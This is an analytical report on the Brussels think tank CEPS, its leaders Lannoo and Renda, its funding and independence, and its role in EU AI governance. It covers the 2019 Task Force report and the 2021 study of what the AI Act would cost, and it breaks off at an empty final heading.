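# The Centre for European Policy Studies, Karel Lannoo and Andrea Renda in EU AI governance

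## How CEPS is led and paid for

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) is a think tank in Brussels that researches European Union (EU) policy and hosts debates about it. It dates from 1983 and is a non-profit international association under Belgian law. CEPS lists several fields of work, including finance, migration, energy, trade and artificial intelligence (AI). Its *Annual Report 2025* gives 81 staff, 201 publications, 105 events and about 160 members.

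CEPS's involvement in EU AI policy began in 2018, when the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed CEPS researcher Andrea Renda to an expert group on AI strategy. CEPS published a report on AI the following year, and in 2021 it worked with two consultancies on a study of what the EU's planned AI law would cost. Renda has since become director of research, and Karel Lannoo has been chief executive since 2000.

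### EU lawmaking and the AI Act

The Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws. It normally publishes an impact assessment with an important proposal, which is its own analysis of the options, costs and benefits, and it often pays outside researchers for the evidence. The proposal then goes to the directly elected European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. Both can amend the text, and it becomes law only when both adopt the same version. Many details remain undecided even then, because the Commission has to write guidelines and standards bodies have to draft technical standards. A think tank has no vote at any stage, but it can supply evidence before the proposal, argue over amendments while Parliament and Council negotiate, or advise on how to apply the finished law.

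The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, took this route. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. High-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses who gets a loan, may go on the market only if they meet listed requirements, including documentation and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes face a lighter requirement that people be able to know they are dealing with a machine or artificial content. Most other uses, such as spam filters, face few or no new obligations. *The European Union A.I. Act 2024* (2025), an occasional paper from the research organisation ORF, calls the tiered approach novel but criticises its rigid categories and uneven standards of risk assessment.

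General-purpose AI models fit badly into a scheme that sorts by use, since one model can do many tasks and end up in many products. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for them; Parliament and the Council added these during the negotiations. Developers must document such models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations falls into this category. In 2026 an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

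### The chief executive and the director of research

CEPS divides its leadership between a chief executive, who runs the organisation, and a director of research, who sets the research agenda and is responsible for the quality of its output. A board supervises both.

The first director was the historian Peter Ludlow. Daniel Gros, an economist who had advised the Commission, held the post from 2000 to 2020 and still sits on the board. In October 2020 Cinzia Alcidi, who works on economic policy and jobs, and Steven Blockmans, a foreign policy specialist, jointly took over research. CEPS (2023) announced in September 2023 that the board had chosen Renda to succeed them.

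Lannoo is a finance specialist. According to CEPS's *Karel Lannoo*, he studied philosophy and modern history at Leuven, interned in the Commission's press service under Jacques Delors, and freelanced for years for a *Financial Times* newsletter on financial regulation. His books cover capital markets and the financial crisis. From 2006 to 2018 he was an independent director of BME, which runs Spain's securities markets and was a corporate member of CEPS in 2025. According to a biographical note in EESC's *The surprise guest*, he also serves on the boards of companies and foundations and on an advisory body of the Dutch markets regulator.

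Lannoo made his clearest recent statement on regulation in February 2025, in *The competitiveness obsession*, an essay for the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups. He objected to treating competitiveness and deregulation as the same thing. He pointed out that EU campaigns to simplify legislation go back to 1996 and treat the symptoms of complexity, which is caused by the way the EU takes decisions and by poor enforcement. He also disputed the diagnosis of weak competitiveness. EU productivity has fallen behind that of the United States and energy costs at least 50% more, but the EU runs a trade surplus and had a budget deficit of about 3.5% of GDP in 2024, against 6.4% in the US. (The surplus is weak evidence, since it can also come from low demand at home.) On energy, he thought the EU had too little common policy,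 since it has a single market for distribution while production remains under national control.

Lannoo devotes three sentences of that essay to digital rules, all of them questions. He asks whether no regulation would be better, and whether Europe wants American-style free speech without content moderation or the oligopolistic market it has now. He does not mention AI, on which he appears to have written almost nothing, and one can infer from the essay only a general distrust of deregulation as a programme. For CEPS's views on AI, one has to look to Renda.

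Renda joined CEPS in 2005 and holds a doctorate in law and economics from Rotterdam. He heads the unit on Global Governance, Regulation, Innovation and the Digital Economy (GRID), and kept that job when he became director of research. CEPS's *Andrea Renda* lists numerous outside posts, many of them advisory. He was vice-chair of a group that advises the Commission's research department, a fellow of the Commission's industry department for 2023, and co-chair of an OECD working group on AI risk. He also directed an EU-funded project that supported the working groups of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. He therefore advises some of the institutions that pay for CEPS's research, which is common among Brussels policy experts but relevant to the rest of this report.

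His influence over the agenda shows in CEPS's *2026-27 Research priorities* (2026), which he signed. In it, he promises to press institutions to simplify legislation "for long-term wellbeing, not short-term regulatory relief", a position close to Lannoo's.

The board appointed Renda for three years from 1 November 2023, so his term ended at the end of October 2026. Two profiles on CEPS-run websites, CEPS Academy's *Andrea Renda* and AI World's *Andrea Renda*, listed him with the title that summer. As of 5 December 2026, CEPS does not appear to have announced a renewal or a successor.

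### Where the money comes from

In its accounts of 2025 CEPS breaks down its income as follows, leaving out money that it passes on to project partners.

| Source of income, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Commission research grants | 27.4% |
| Foundation grants | 16.2% |
| Membership fees | 13.5% |
| Projects for private organisations | 11.7% |
| Commission tenders | 8.4% |
| Event sponsorship and fees | 6.9% |
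| Tenders from other EU institutions | 5.2% |
| European Parliament framework contracts | 4.8% |
| Projects for national governments | 3.0% |
| Projects for international institutions | 2.9% |

The four EU lines in the chart add up to 45.8%, but CEPS puts the EU share at "just over 40%" in the accompanying text. Different definitions don't explain the gap, because the text also counts the Commission, the Parliament and other EU agencies. The text also gives 10% for private projects, while the chart gives 11.7%. The itemised figures sum to 100%, so 45.8% is the better number to use. Some of this EU money pays for work on AI. For example, CEPS takes part in AIOLIA, a research project that aims to turn the AI Act and similar rules into practical ethics guidance for designers.

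CEPS's income from companies is harder to isolate. Membership fees, private projects and events together provide 32.1% of its income, but the corporate share must be lower because embassies, regulators and charities also pay membership fees. Corporate members were CEPS's largest source of income around the year 2000, but membership fees of all kinds had fallen to 17.3% of income by 2023 and 13.5% by 2025.

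CEPS charges companies €30,000 a year for premium membership and €15,000 for ordinary membership. Trade associations pay €10,000, premium institutional members €7,000, and other institutions between €1,000 and €2,500, with a €500 rate for civil society organisations. The corporate members listed for 2025 include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, which all have a direct interest in EU digital law. At the published rates, these six would together pay between €90,000 and €180,000 a year, depending on how many are premium members. Institutional members include a technology industry lobby group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, as well as a Danish trade union confederation and the Danish Refugee Council.

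No member may contribute more than 2.5% of CEPS's annual income. Membership fees alone are far below that limit. A €30,000 fee would reach it only if CEPS had an annual income of €1.2 million, which could hardly pay 81 people. If its income were €10 million, for example, one company could give €250,000 through fees, sponsorship and commissioned projects combined.

### What a Task Force is and what it costs to join

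Much of the contact between companies and CEPS researchers happens in Task Forces, in which members and invited experts meet several times on one subject before CEPS publishes a report. *Next steps for EU law and regulation for the digital world* (2025), CEPS's prospectus for a Task Force on EU digital law, describes the procedure. As rapporteurs, CEPS staff run the meetings, do their own research and write the draft. Participants can present material, send written contributions and supply data, which CEPS asks to be "objective and fact-based but not necessarily neutral". Under the Chatham House rule, nobody may reveal who said what. Participants comment on the draft, but CEPS staff alone are responsible for the final text, and a standard disclaimer states that members do not necessarily endorse it.

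This Task Force planned four full-day workshops between November 2025 and January 2026, the last partly on the AI Act. Renda was one of its three rapporteurs. The report was due in April 2026, but CEPS scheduled its public launch for 4 September.

A second task force runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and covers the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission's plan to speed up the use of AI in industry and government. The task force has three tracks (health care, transport and the public sector), each with three sessions. The fees below exclude 21% VAT and come from the digital-law prospectus and the one CEPS (2026) issued for the Apply AI Task Force in March.

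| Participant | Digital law | Apply AI, all three tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Premium corporate member | free | free |
| Corporate or association member | €2,500 | €5,500 |
| Premium institutional member | €1,000 | free |
| Institutional member | €1,500 | €3,200 |
| Non-member company or association | €5,000 | €10,000 |
| Non-member institution | €2,000 | €4,000 |
| Non-member civil society organisation | €500 | €1,100 |
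| Academic | free | free |

These are small sums for a large company, and the lower rates make it easier for others to take part. Staff time, rather than price, is probably what keeps a small charity from attending nine working sessions.

### How independent is it?

CEPS calls itself independent and gives its reasons in an integrity statement, *Independence of research*. It has no institutional position, so its researchers speak for themselves and often disagree. It wins most research projects in open competition, and no contract may fix findings or recommendations in advance. Outside referees usually review larger projects awarded without competition. Members may take part in activities but can "in no circumstances" determine research results, meeting agendas or policy recommendations. Staff must declare outside interests to the chairman of the board every year, but CEPS does not commit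 to publishing these declarations.

The cap is a fairly convincing defence against pressure from any single company, because no one firm gives enough for CEPS to depend on it. It does much less to protect against pressure from an industry whose members want similar things, because it applies to each donor separately. Six technology companies, each giving the maximum, could together provide 15% of CEPS's income, though nothing suggests that they come close to this.

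The cap also does not apply to EU institutions, the largest funder, which provide nearly half of CEPS's income. Most of that comes from the Commission, which proposes the laws that CEPS analyses. Competitive tenders limit favouritism in awarding contracts, but the Commission still decides which questions it will pay to have answered. CEPS replies that its fellows "do not shy away from" criticising EU institutions, and that a board of independent figures oversees it. But the board itself has close ties to the institutions. Its chair, Elżbieta Bieńkowska, and at least four other members are former European commissioners. Etienne Davignon, also a former commissioner, had served on the board for over 30 years when he died, CEPS (2026) reported in May. Cecilia Malmström, one of the former commissioners on the board, is a senior adviser at the law firm Covington, which is a corporate member of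 CEPS.

CEPS's claim to independence is weakest on the choice of research subjects. CEPS says in its annual report that it refuses any donation that might compromise its "absolute independence in setting our research priorities", but two pages later it lists "input on CEPS research priorities" among the benefits of membership. Giving members input does not give them control, and it is normal for a think tank to ask its members about their concerns, but "absolute" is too strong a word for this arrangement.

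In the Apply AI prospectus, CEPS goes further and offers sponsorship to any organisation that wants "a leading role in shaping the Task Force's agenda", which seems to conflict with the rule that members cannot determine the agenda of meetings. It also offers participants "co-authorship of sectoral blueprints" and credit in the final documents, whereas the digital-law prospectus attributes the report to CEPS researchers alone. Some of this may be sales language that the researchers ignore once work begins, but outsiders cannot easily check, because the Chatham House rule hides which participant asked for which change to a draft. The Apply AI prospectus names Renda as the contact for sponsorship enquiries. As director of research, he was also responsible for the quality of CEPS's research.

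## Advice before the law: the expert group and the 2019 Task Force report

Renda began two AI projects in June 2018. CEPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice for prospective participants, gave 18 June as the planned date for the first meeting of the Task Force he led. On 27 June he attended the first meeting of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The Commission would not propose the AI Act for almost three more years, and people in both groups were arguing about whether the EU needed a general law on AI.

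### The expert group and its outputs

The Commission invited applications in March 2018 and appointed 52 people to the expert group in June. National Law Review's *European Commission Appoints Experts For Group on AI* (2018) describes them as representatives of academia, civil society and industry. Google, IBM, the consumer federation BEUC and the digital rights group Access Now had seats. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group. Besides its work on ethics, the group was to help the Commission prepare legislative proposals, according to the mandate in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Commission's *The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) records that officials divided the members into two working groups, one for ethics guidelines and the other for policy and investment.

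The group published draft guidelines on 18 December 2018. SwissCore's *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence for Europe* reports that the draft drew more than 500 comments. The final text followed in April 2019. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group's work for the Commission, calls it a comprehensive framework in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The guidelines are voluntary. They define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for all AI systems.

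| Requirement | What the guidelines ask for | Closest articles of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed choices about the system, and someone can supervise it and step in | 14, 26 |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system resists attacks, has a fallback plan and gives accurate, reproducible results | 9, 15 |
| Privacy and data governance | Developers protect personal data and control its quality and who has access to it | 10 |
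| Transparency | Developers can trace and explain decisions, and people know when they are dealing with a machine | 11–13, 50, 86 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias, and people of all ages and abilities can use it | 10, 16 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Developers consider energy use and the effects on society and democracy | 95 (voluntary) |
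| Accountability | Auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress | 17, 73, 85 |

Most of the articles in the last column bind only high-risk systems. The requirement on societal and environmental well-being has the least legal force, because Article 95 merely encourages companies to adopt voluntary codes of conduct on it.

The Commission wrote in its 2021 proposal for the Act that it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. Recital 27 of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, also lists the guidelines' seven requirements.

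In June 2019 the group published its second output, 33 policy and investment recommendations. The European Commission describes their aims as sustainability, growth, competitiveness and inclusion. Among other things, the group asked for regulation in proportion to risk and more money for research and skills. It published two more documents in July 2020, when its mandate ended. One, an assessment list, turns the seven requirements into a questionnaire that developers can fill in themselves. The other applies the recommendations to the public sector, health care, and manufacturing and the internet of things.

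### What Renda did as a member

There is little public evidence of Renda's own contribution. The minutes of the first meeting record his attendance but do not attribute comments to individual members. In *The role of experts in the decision-making process of the European Union*, a master's thesis that uses the group as its case study, Zara (2024) notes that the influence of Commission expert groups is hard to research because their meetings are secret. No public record appears to show which passages Renda drafted, if any.

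The expert group and Renda's Task Force overlapped publicly from the start. Commission officials encouraged members of the group to write for Futurium, the Commission's online discussion platform. The day after the first meeting, Renda used the platform to announce the second meeting of his Task Force (Renda 2018, *CEPS Task Force on Artificial Intelligence*). He also published a post there, signed as both a CEPS researcher and a member of the expert group.

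### The dispute over industry and red lines

The group's best-known critic was one of its own members, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. In slides for an event at the European Parliament in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and complained that they no longer contained any non-negotiable "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were originally asked to define these.

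In an April 2019 op-ed, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger wrote that their list had included lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. By his account, Ala-Pietilä asked him to take out the word "non-negotiable", and then industry representatives and some other members insisted on removing "red lines" as well. The published text has "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger also objected that only four of the 52 members were ethicists. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) explained that by "ethics washing" he meant that companies cultivate ethical debates to delay binding law.

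Access Now took a similar view. Its policy analyst Daniel Leufer said it had criticised industry's dominance and pushed for regulation and red lines, according to Journalist Support's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*. The article also reports that Access Now itself receives money from technology companies, and that the Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence because they contained personal data, so outsiders cannot check for conflicts of interest. Some members disclosed their interests elsewhere. Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, stated in a journal article that Google had funded part of his research.

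Neither the Commission nor Ala-Pietilä appears to have answered Metzinger's account directly, but there are reasons to qualify it. Metzinger himself called the guidelines the best document in the world on the subject. Industry pressure may not fully explain the softer wording, since Renda (2019) mentions in *Artificial Intelligence*, the CEPS Task Force report, that the experts had failed to agree on some of the critical concerns. The group also recommended one firm prohibition in June 2019, on the mass scoring of individuals.

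Metzinger later made the opposite complaint, that the Commission had paid too little attention to the group. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, wrote that the Commission's February 2020 White Paper on AI had failed to take its own experts' advice.

### The CEPS Task Force

If industry dominated the expert group, it dominated the CEPS Task Force far more. The report lists 39 members. By affiliation, 31 of them came from companies, business associations or consultancies, among them Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel and Microsoft. Many were in charge of government relations or public policy. The rest included two researchers from the Commission's in-house science service and a former member of the European Parliament. In his introduction Renda says that civil society representatives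 took part, but the list contains no consumer group, trade union or digital rights organisation. (Most members of a CEPS Task Force pay to take part, which may be one reason.)

The 26 guest speakers were a more balanced set, and about half worked at universities or research institutes. Three were also members of the expert group: Floridi, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. At least two Commission officials who attended the expert group's first meeting, Bjoern Juretzki and Jim Dratwa, also spoke to the Task Force. Because of this overlap, an idea that appears in both groups' documents could have started in either group or somewhere else.

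The Task Force met four times in 2018. CEPS had planned to present the report that September, but it came out in February 2019. The delay allowed Renda to review the expert group's December draft, so he was publicly criticising the work of a group he belonged to. The report states that its views are his own and not necessarily those of CEPS or the Task Force's members. Yet many of the 44 recommendations begin with what "the CEPS Task Force" found or preferred. The safest reading is that they are Renda's conclusions after hearing the members, not a position that Google or Microsoft signed.

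### What the report argued

Renda described AI as a broad family of techniques that work as part of larger computer systems. He wrote that all existing applications were "narrow" and that artificial general intelligence was "pure speculation". He wanted AI handled "with care, not with fear". He took two dangers most seriously: deliberate misuse, such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and unintended bias. He considered bias harder for policymakers to address, because data from an unequal society will usually reproduce its inequalities and no algorithm is neutral. He also warned that governments trying to save money might leave poorer people with "junk AI", such as cheap bots in place of doctors and small-claims judges.

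Renda thought that only the EU could lead on responsible AI, because China was investing heavily and collecting data by intrusive means, while the US government was largely leaving the matter to companies. He wanted the EU to tie AI to the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets on poverty, education, climate and other problems that UN members agreed in 2015 to meet by 2030. He regretted that both the draft guidelines and the Commission's plan for AI investment left these goals out.

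The main proposal on ethics was to sort principles into three levels. "Lawful AI" would cover duties that already follow from EU law, such as data protection and respect for human dignity. "Responsible AI" would cover good practice, including transparency and human involvement. "Sustainable AI" would mean actively serving the 2030 goals, and Renda wanted to require it only in a few settings, such as public services and public procurement. He argued that without such a hierarchy, the EU would have to enforce either every principle, which would mean "massive over-regulation", or none.

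The final guidelines met some of Renda's objections. Some Task Force members had found the draft's list of ten requirements too long and repetitive. The expert group merged four pairs (robustness with safety, for example), kept two requirements and added one on society and the environment, for a total of seven. It also dropped "do good" from its core principles, as Renda had urged, on the grounds that it would rule out most ordinary commercial software. But it rejected his hierarchy and declared all seven requirements equally important. The group received more than 500 other comments, so it could easily have made the same changes without the CEPS report.

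The report favoured "monitored self-regulation", in which the Commission would publish the guidelines, watch the market, and consider stronger measures only if companies fell short. Renda did not see sufficient grounds for public certification or mandatory standards, since early standards can lock an industry into inferior technology. He seems to have changed his mind within months. In mid-2019, around the launch of the guidelines' trial phase, the data protection consultancy Aphaia reported on its blog that he preferred proactive regulation to self-regulation. This one-sentence paraphrase is weak evidence, but the February report may have reflected the Task Force's views more than his own.

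He recommended a "relative strict" liability regime. People harmed by an AI product would not have to prove fault, but the producer would keep some defences, for instance that nobody could have foreseen the damage when the product went on sale. He advised Europe to invest selectively. It should try to lead in manufacturing, health care, transport and finance, catch up in cybersecurity and defence, and accept that American and Chinese firms dominated most consumer services. He also proposed a "Mission IT", a new institution or cluster of institutions to coordinate research, education and industrial policy.

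### Human oversight, from advice to legal duty

The December 2018 draft said that the more autonomy an AI system has, the stricter its governance should be, and that users should be able to depart from its recommendations. Renda thought this left open whether "oversight" meant a human who takes part in every decision, one who can intervene in time, or one who is responsible for any harm. He generally preferred the last. He considered a doctor's involvement essential in medical diagnosis but saw little sense in keeping a human in the loop of a self-driving car. He also warned that if people are liable for overriding a machine but not for accepting its output, they will accept the output even when it is plainly wrong.

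The final guidelines allow a person to oversee a system by intervening in each decision, monitoring the system as it runs, or keeping overall command, including over whether to use it at all. The group conceded that intervening in each decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and it asked for more testing where oversight is weaker. In the 2020 assessment list, this guidance became questions, such as whether the overseers have been trained and whether there is a "stop button".

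Article 14 of the AI Act turns much of this into law. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

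The legal duty is narrower than the advice, because it covers only high-risk systems and leaves out the guidelines' idea of overseeing a system's economic and social effects. Within that scope it is much stronger, because it specifies who must do what, and companies that breach it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties, so they do not apply yet. Article 14 does not adopt Renda's preferred reading, since it requires that a human be able to intervene but does not settle who pays when something goes wrong.

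### The Task Force's other recommendations and the Act

Several other recommendations have counterparts in the Act. Renda wanted obligations to depend on how a system is used, and the Act does this, although it sorts uses by risk and he sorted principles by how binding they should be. He wanted people to know when they are dealing with a machine, which Article 50 now requires. He also called for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, and under Article 57 every member state must set up at least one.

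None of these ideas was unique to CEPS. Renda's own report cites a 2018 Californian law on undisclosed bots and an EU ethics advisory group's statement on the right to know that an interface is not human. According to the minutes of the expert group's first meeting, the Commission brought up sandboxes, and an unnamed participant asked about the Sustainable Development Goals.

The Act's prohibitions only partly match the report. Renda argued that social scoring was incompatible with fundamental rights, and the Act bans it. He listed predictive policing as a borderline case, whereas the Act prohibits using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict that they will commit a crime. He would have outlawed lethal autonomous weapons unless humans remained accountable for them, but the Act exempts military uses. To protect innovation, he wanted the strictest rules to depend mainly on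 what a system was designed to do, with liability dealing with unintended harm. The Act departs from this principle by banning manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour, even if that was not the objective.

Contrary to this advice, the EU chose law over self-regulation. High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment before they go on sale, and companies usually show compliance by following technical standards. Renda had left room for stricter rules if monitoring showed that companies were ignoring the guidelines, but the Commission proposed its law only two years after the final guidelines came out.

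The Act has no liability regime. The Commission proposed a separate, fault-based directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Renda's recommendation is closer to the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes producers liable without fault but lets them argue in their defence that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. The previous directive, from 1985, worked in much the same way, and Renda had considered the existing framework "largely adequate".

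The 2030 goals, which mattered most to him, are not binding under the Act, and Mission IT was a matter for the research budget. The report contains no equivalent of the Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models.

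## The 2021 study of what the AI Act would cost

While the Commission was drafting the AI Act, it paid CEPS and two consultancies to estimate what the law would cost companies. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) put the cost of the main requirements at about 17% of the price of a typical AI system. Critics of the Act soon cited the figure, often without its conditions.

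DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, ordered the study. It used a framework contract, a standing agreement with selected suppliers, according to CEPS's project web page, *Study to support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. Renda led a team of 13, with six from CEPS, four from ICF and three from Wavestone. They did much of the work in late 2020 and completed the manuscript in April 2021, the month the Commission proposed the Act.

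This support study is separate from the Commission's own impact assessment, though the two are easy to confuse. Officials took cost figures from the study for the assessment and changed some of them. The Commission does not guarantee the accuracy of the study's data, and according to a notice at the front, the views are the authors' own.

### The literature review and the consultation

The first part of the study reviews research on the risks of AI and compares national policies. Renda and colleagues found strong evidence that some uses of AI can affect every right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Discrimination was perhaps the best documented problem. They concluded that the risk depends heavily on a system's use and context, which supports the Act's approach of regulating by use. They also looked at Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US, and found that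 no country had yet attempted a comprehensive law for all sectors. The closest match to the Act's tiers was a proposal by Germany's Data Ethics Commission for five levels of risk, with full or partial bans at the top.

For the second part, the team analysed 408 position papers and 6,667 answers to 18 free-text questions from the public consultation on the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI. The most common complaint in the papers, found in at least 74 of them, was that the definition of "high-risk" was unclear or needed work. Businesses tended to find the definition of AI too broad, while academics and NGOs tended to find it too narrow. At least 23% of the papers broadly agreed with the requirements the Commission had in mind for high-risk systems, and at least 12% disagreed.

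Only about 11% of the respondents' papers mentioned compliance costs, and up to 84% did not mention costs at all. The team therefore had to build its own estimates, which make up the third part of the study, and tested them in workshops with companies, accreditation bodies and standards organisations, and in follow-up interviews.

### How the study reaches 17%

The team used the Standard Cost Model, a common method for estimating the burden of a new rule. Analysts list the tasks the rule creates, estimate how long a normally efficient firm needs for each, and multiply the time by an hourly wage. Renda and colleagues adapted time estimates from German government tables and set the wage at €32, the EU average for the information and communication sector. They then added the cost of extra staff and purchases.

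They did this for an imaginary "AI unit", a system that costs €170,000 to develop. A system that costs twice as much counts as two units. The five requirements come from the White Paper and overlap with the expert group's seven.

| Requirement | Hours of work | Cost of those hours | Extra staff and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | none | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
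| Provision of information | 113 | €3,627 | none | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The extra spending of €29,277 is 17.2% of €170,000. Most of it is for part-time specialists, such as a data scientist who spends a tenth of the year on human oversight. Another €5,000 pays for security testing.

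The wage and the price of the system are both open to question. Several experts told Renda and colleagues that €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, but the team kept the figure because those experts worked in richer countries and the study needed an EU average. Doubling the wage for the 343 hours would raise the total to about €40,000, or 24% of the system's price.

The €170,000 comes from price guides on the websites of three technology and marketing firms. Renda and colleagues considered the exact amount secondary, because they had asked experts to judge the costs in proportion to it. But they built the estimate from hours of work and fixed purchases, many of which would not be lower for a cheaper system. €29,277 would be 34% of the price of an €85,000 system and 9% of the price of a €340,000 one. The 17% is therefore a rough average, and a small developer with a cheap product could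 face a much higher percentage.

### Firms that already do part of the work

If a firm would test its product anyway, the law does not add the cost of that testing. Economists call such activities "business as usual" and subtract their cost. For a developer that already meets the robustness and accuracy requirement but none of the others, the additional cost is €29,277 minus €10,733, or €18,544, which is 10.9% of the price.

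Renda and colleagues reached almost the same result for the average firm using a different method. They assumed that industries that use a lot of data are better prepared, that IT, the best prepared, would save half the cost, and that other industries would gradually catch up. On these assumptions, the average saving is 36% by 2025, and the cost per system falls to €18,629, or 11%.

Most of that saving comes from the assumption that firms would catch up. For 2020, the same method gives a saving of only about 9%, which would leave the cost at 15.6%. It is reasonable to expect firms to become more efficient with practice, but the team had no data on how fast they adapt when it chose the rate. The team also assumed that the law would take effect in 2022.

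Renda and colleagues estimated the cost for the whole EU by dividing forecasts of AI spending by €170,000 per unit, then multiplying the number of units by the compliance cost of each. Under the higher forecast, Europeans would spend €66 billion on AI in 2025. If the requirements covered every system and firms had done nothing beforehand, compliance would cost €11.4 billion that year. Subtracting what firms would spend anyway reduces this to €7.3 billion. The team then assumed that only 10% of AI would be high-risk, which gives €726 million, or €347 million under the lower forecast. They counted each system's compliance cost only once, although they described it as annual, so the totals would be too low if oversight staff are needed for years.

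### The cost of proving compliance

The conformity assessment is a separate step in which a company proves that it meets the requirements. In some cases the company may do the assessment itself, and in others it must pay a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved for the task.

The study estimated the cost of two routes. In the first, EU-type examination, a notified body examines a single product. The company spends 150 hours on paperwork, which costs €4,800. The notified body charges €18,200 for 16 hours reviewing documents, 19 hours testing and 14 hours auditing. The total of €23,000 is another 13.5% of the system's price. It falls to €16,800 if the product, such as a machine, already has to undergo a similar check. These figures are at the low end of the study's comparisons, which include €25,000 to €35,000 for a French IT security certificate. Experts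 warned that notified bodies rarely, if ever, examine software in this way, because nobody can test it exhaustively.

In the second route, a notified body approves the company's quality management system (its documented procedures for developing and checking products) and then reviews the paperwork for each product. The estimates come mainly from Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a firm with 100 employees and one medical device. A firm without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 at the start, including the first product, and €71,400 a year after that. Most of the annual amount is the salary of one full-time employee. Six of the 11 workshop participants who gave written feedback found Cobbaert's estimates the most realistic.

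The team estimated that a firm with 50 employees would spend a total of €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, or €159,000 to €202,000 if it only had to upgrade an existing system. The team expected the upfront cost to deter some new entrants but thought established firms would keep investing.

### What the Commission took from the study

The Commission considered five options, ranging from a voluntary label to binding rules for all AI. It chose option "3+", which combined binding requirements for high-risk systems with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. The study had estimated costs for only two kinds of law, one covering high-risk systems and one covering all AI, and it did not recommend either. The White Paper had already proposed the five requirements for high-risk systems, so the Commission did not get them from the study.

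The Commission copied the study's exact cost for each requirement, its price of €170,000 and its spending forecasts. But the headline figures in the Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) are much lower than the study's.

| | Support study | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost per system, after business as usual | €18,629 (11%) | €6,000–7,000 (rounded up to 4–5%) |
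| High-risk share of AI | 10% | 5–15% |
| EU compliance cost in 2025 | €347–726 million | €100–500 million |
| EU cost of outside checks in 2025 | €727 million, high forecast | about €100 million |
| Setting up a quality management system | up to €160,000 | not counted |

The cost of outside checks is lower because Renda and colleagues assumed that every high-risk system would go to a notified body, whereas the Commission proposed to let most developers check their own systems.

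The lower compliance cost is harder to defend. Officials left out human oversight because the organisations that use AI systems pay for it, not the suppliers. They also left out robustness and accuracy because any competent company would ensure these anyway. This left about €10,800 per system, from which they subtracted another third for business as usual. But the study's discount for business as usual covered all five requirements together, and robustness and accuracy make up 37% of the total cost, as much as the whole discount. The Commission therefore seems to have subtracted some of the same savings twice. Without the second subtraction, the supplier's cost would be 6.3% of the system's price.

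The treatment of quality management costs is also too generous. The Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said it would be "misleading" to include this cost because most companies that make AI already have such a system. That is plausible for manufacturers of medical devices but less so for a start-up that sells recruitment software, since small firms are less likely to have one, according to the study.

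### The €31 billion claim

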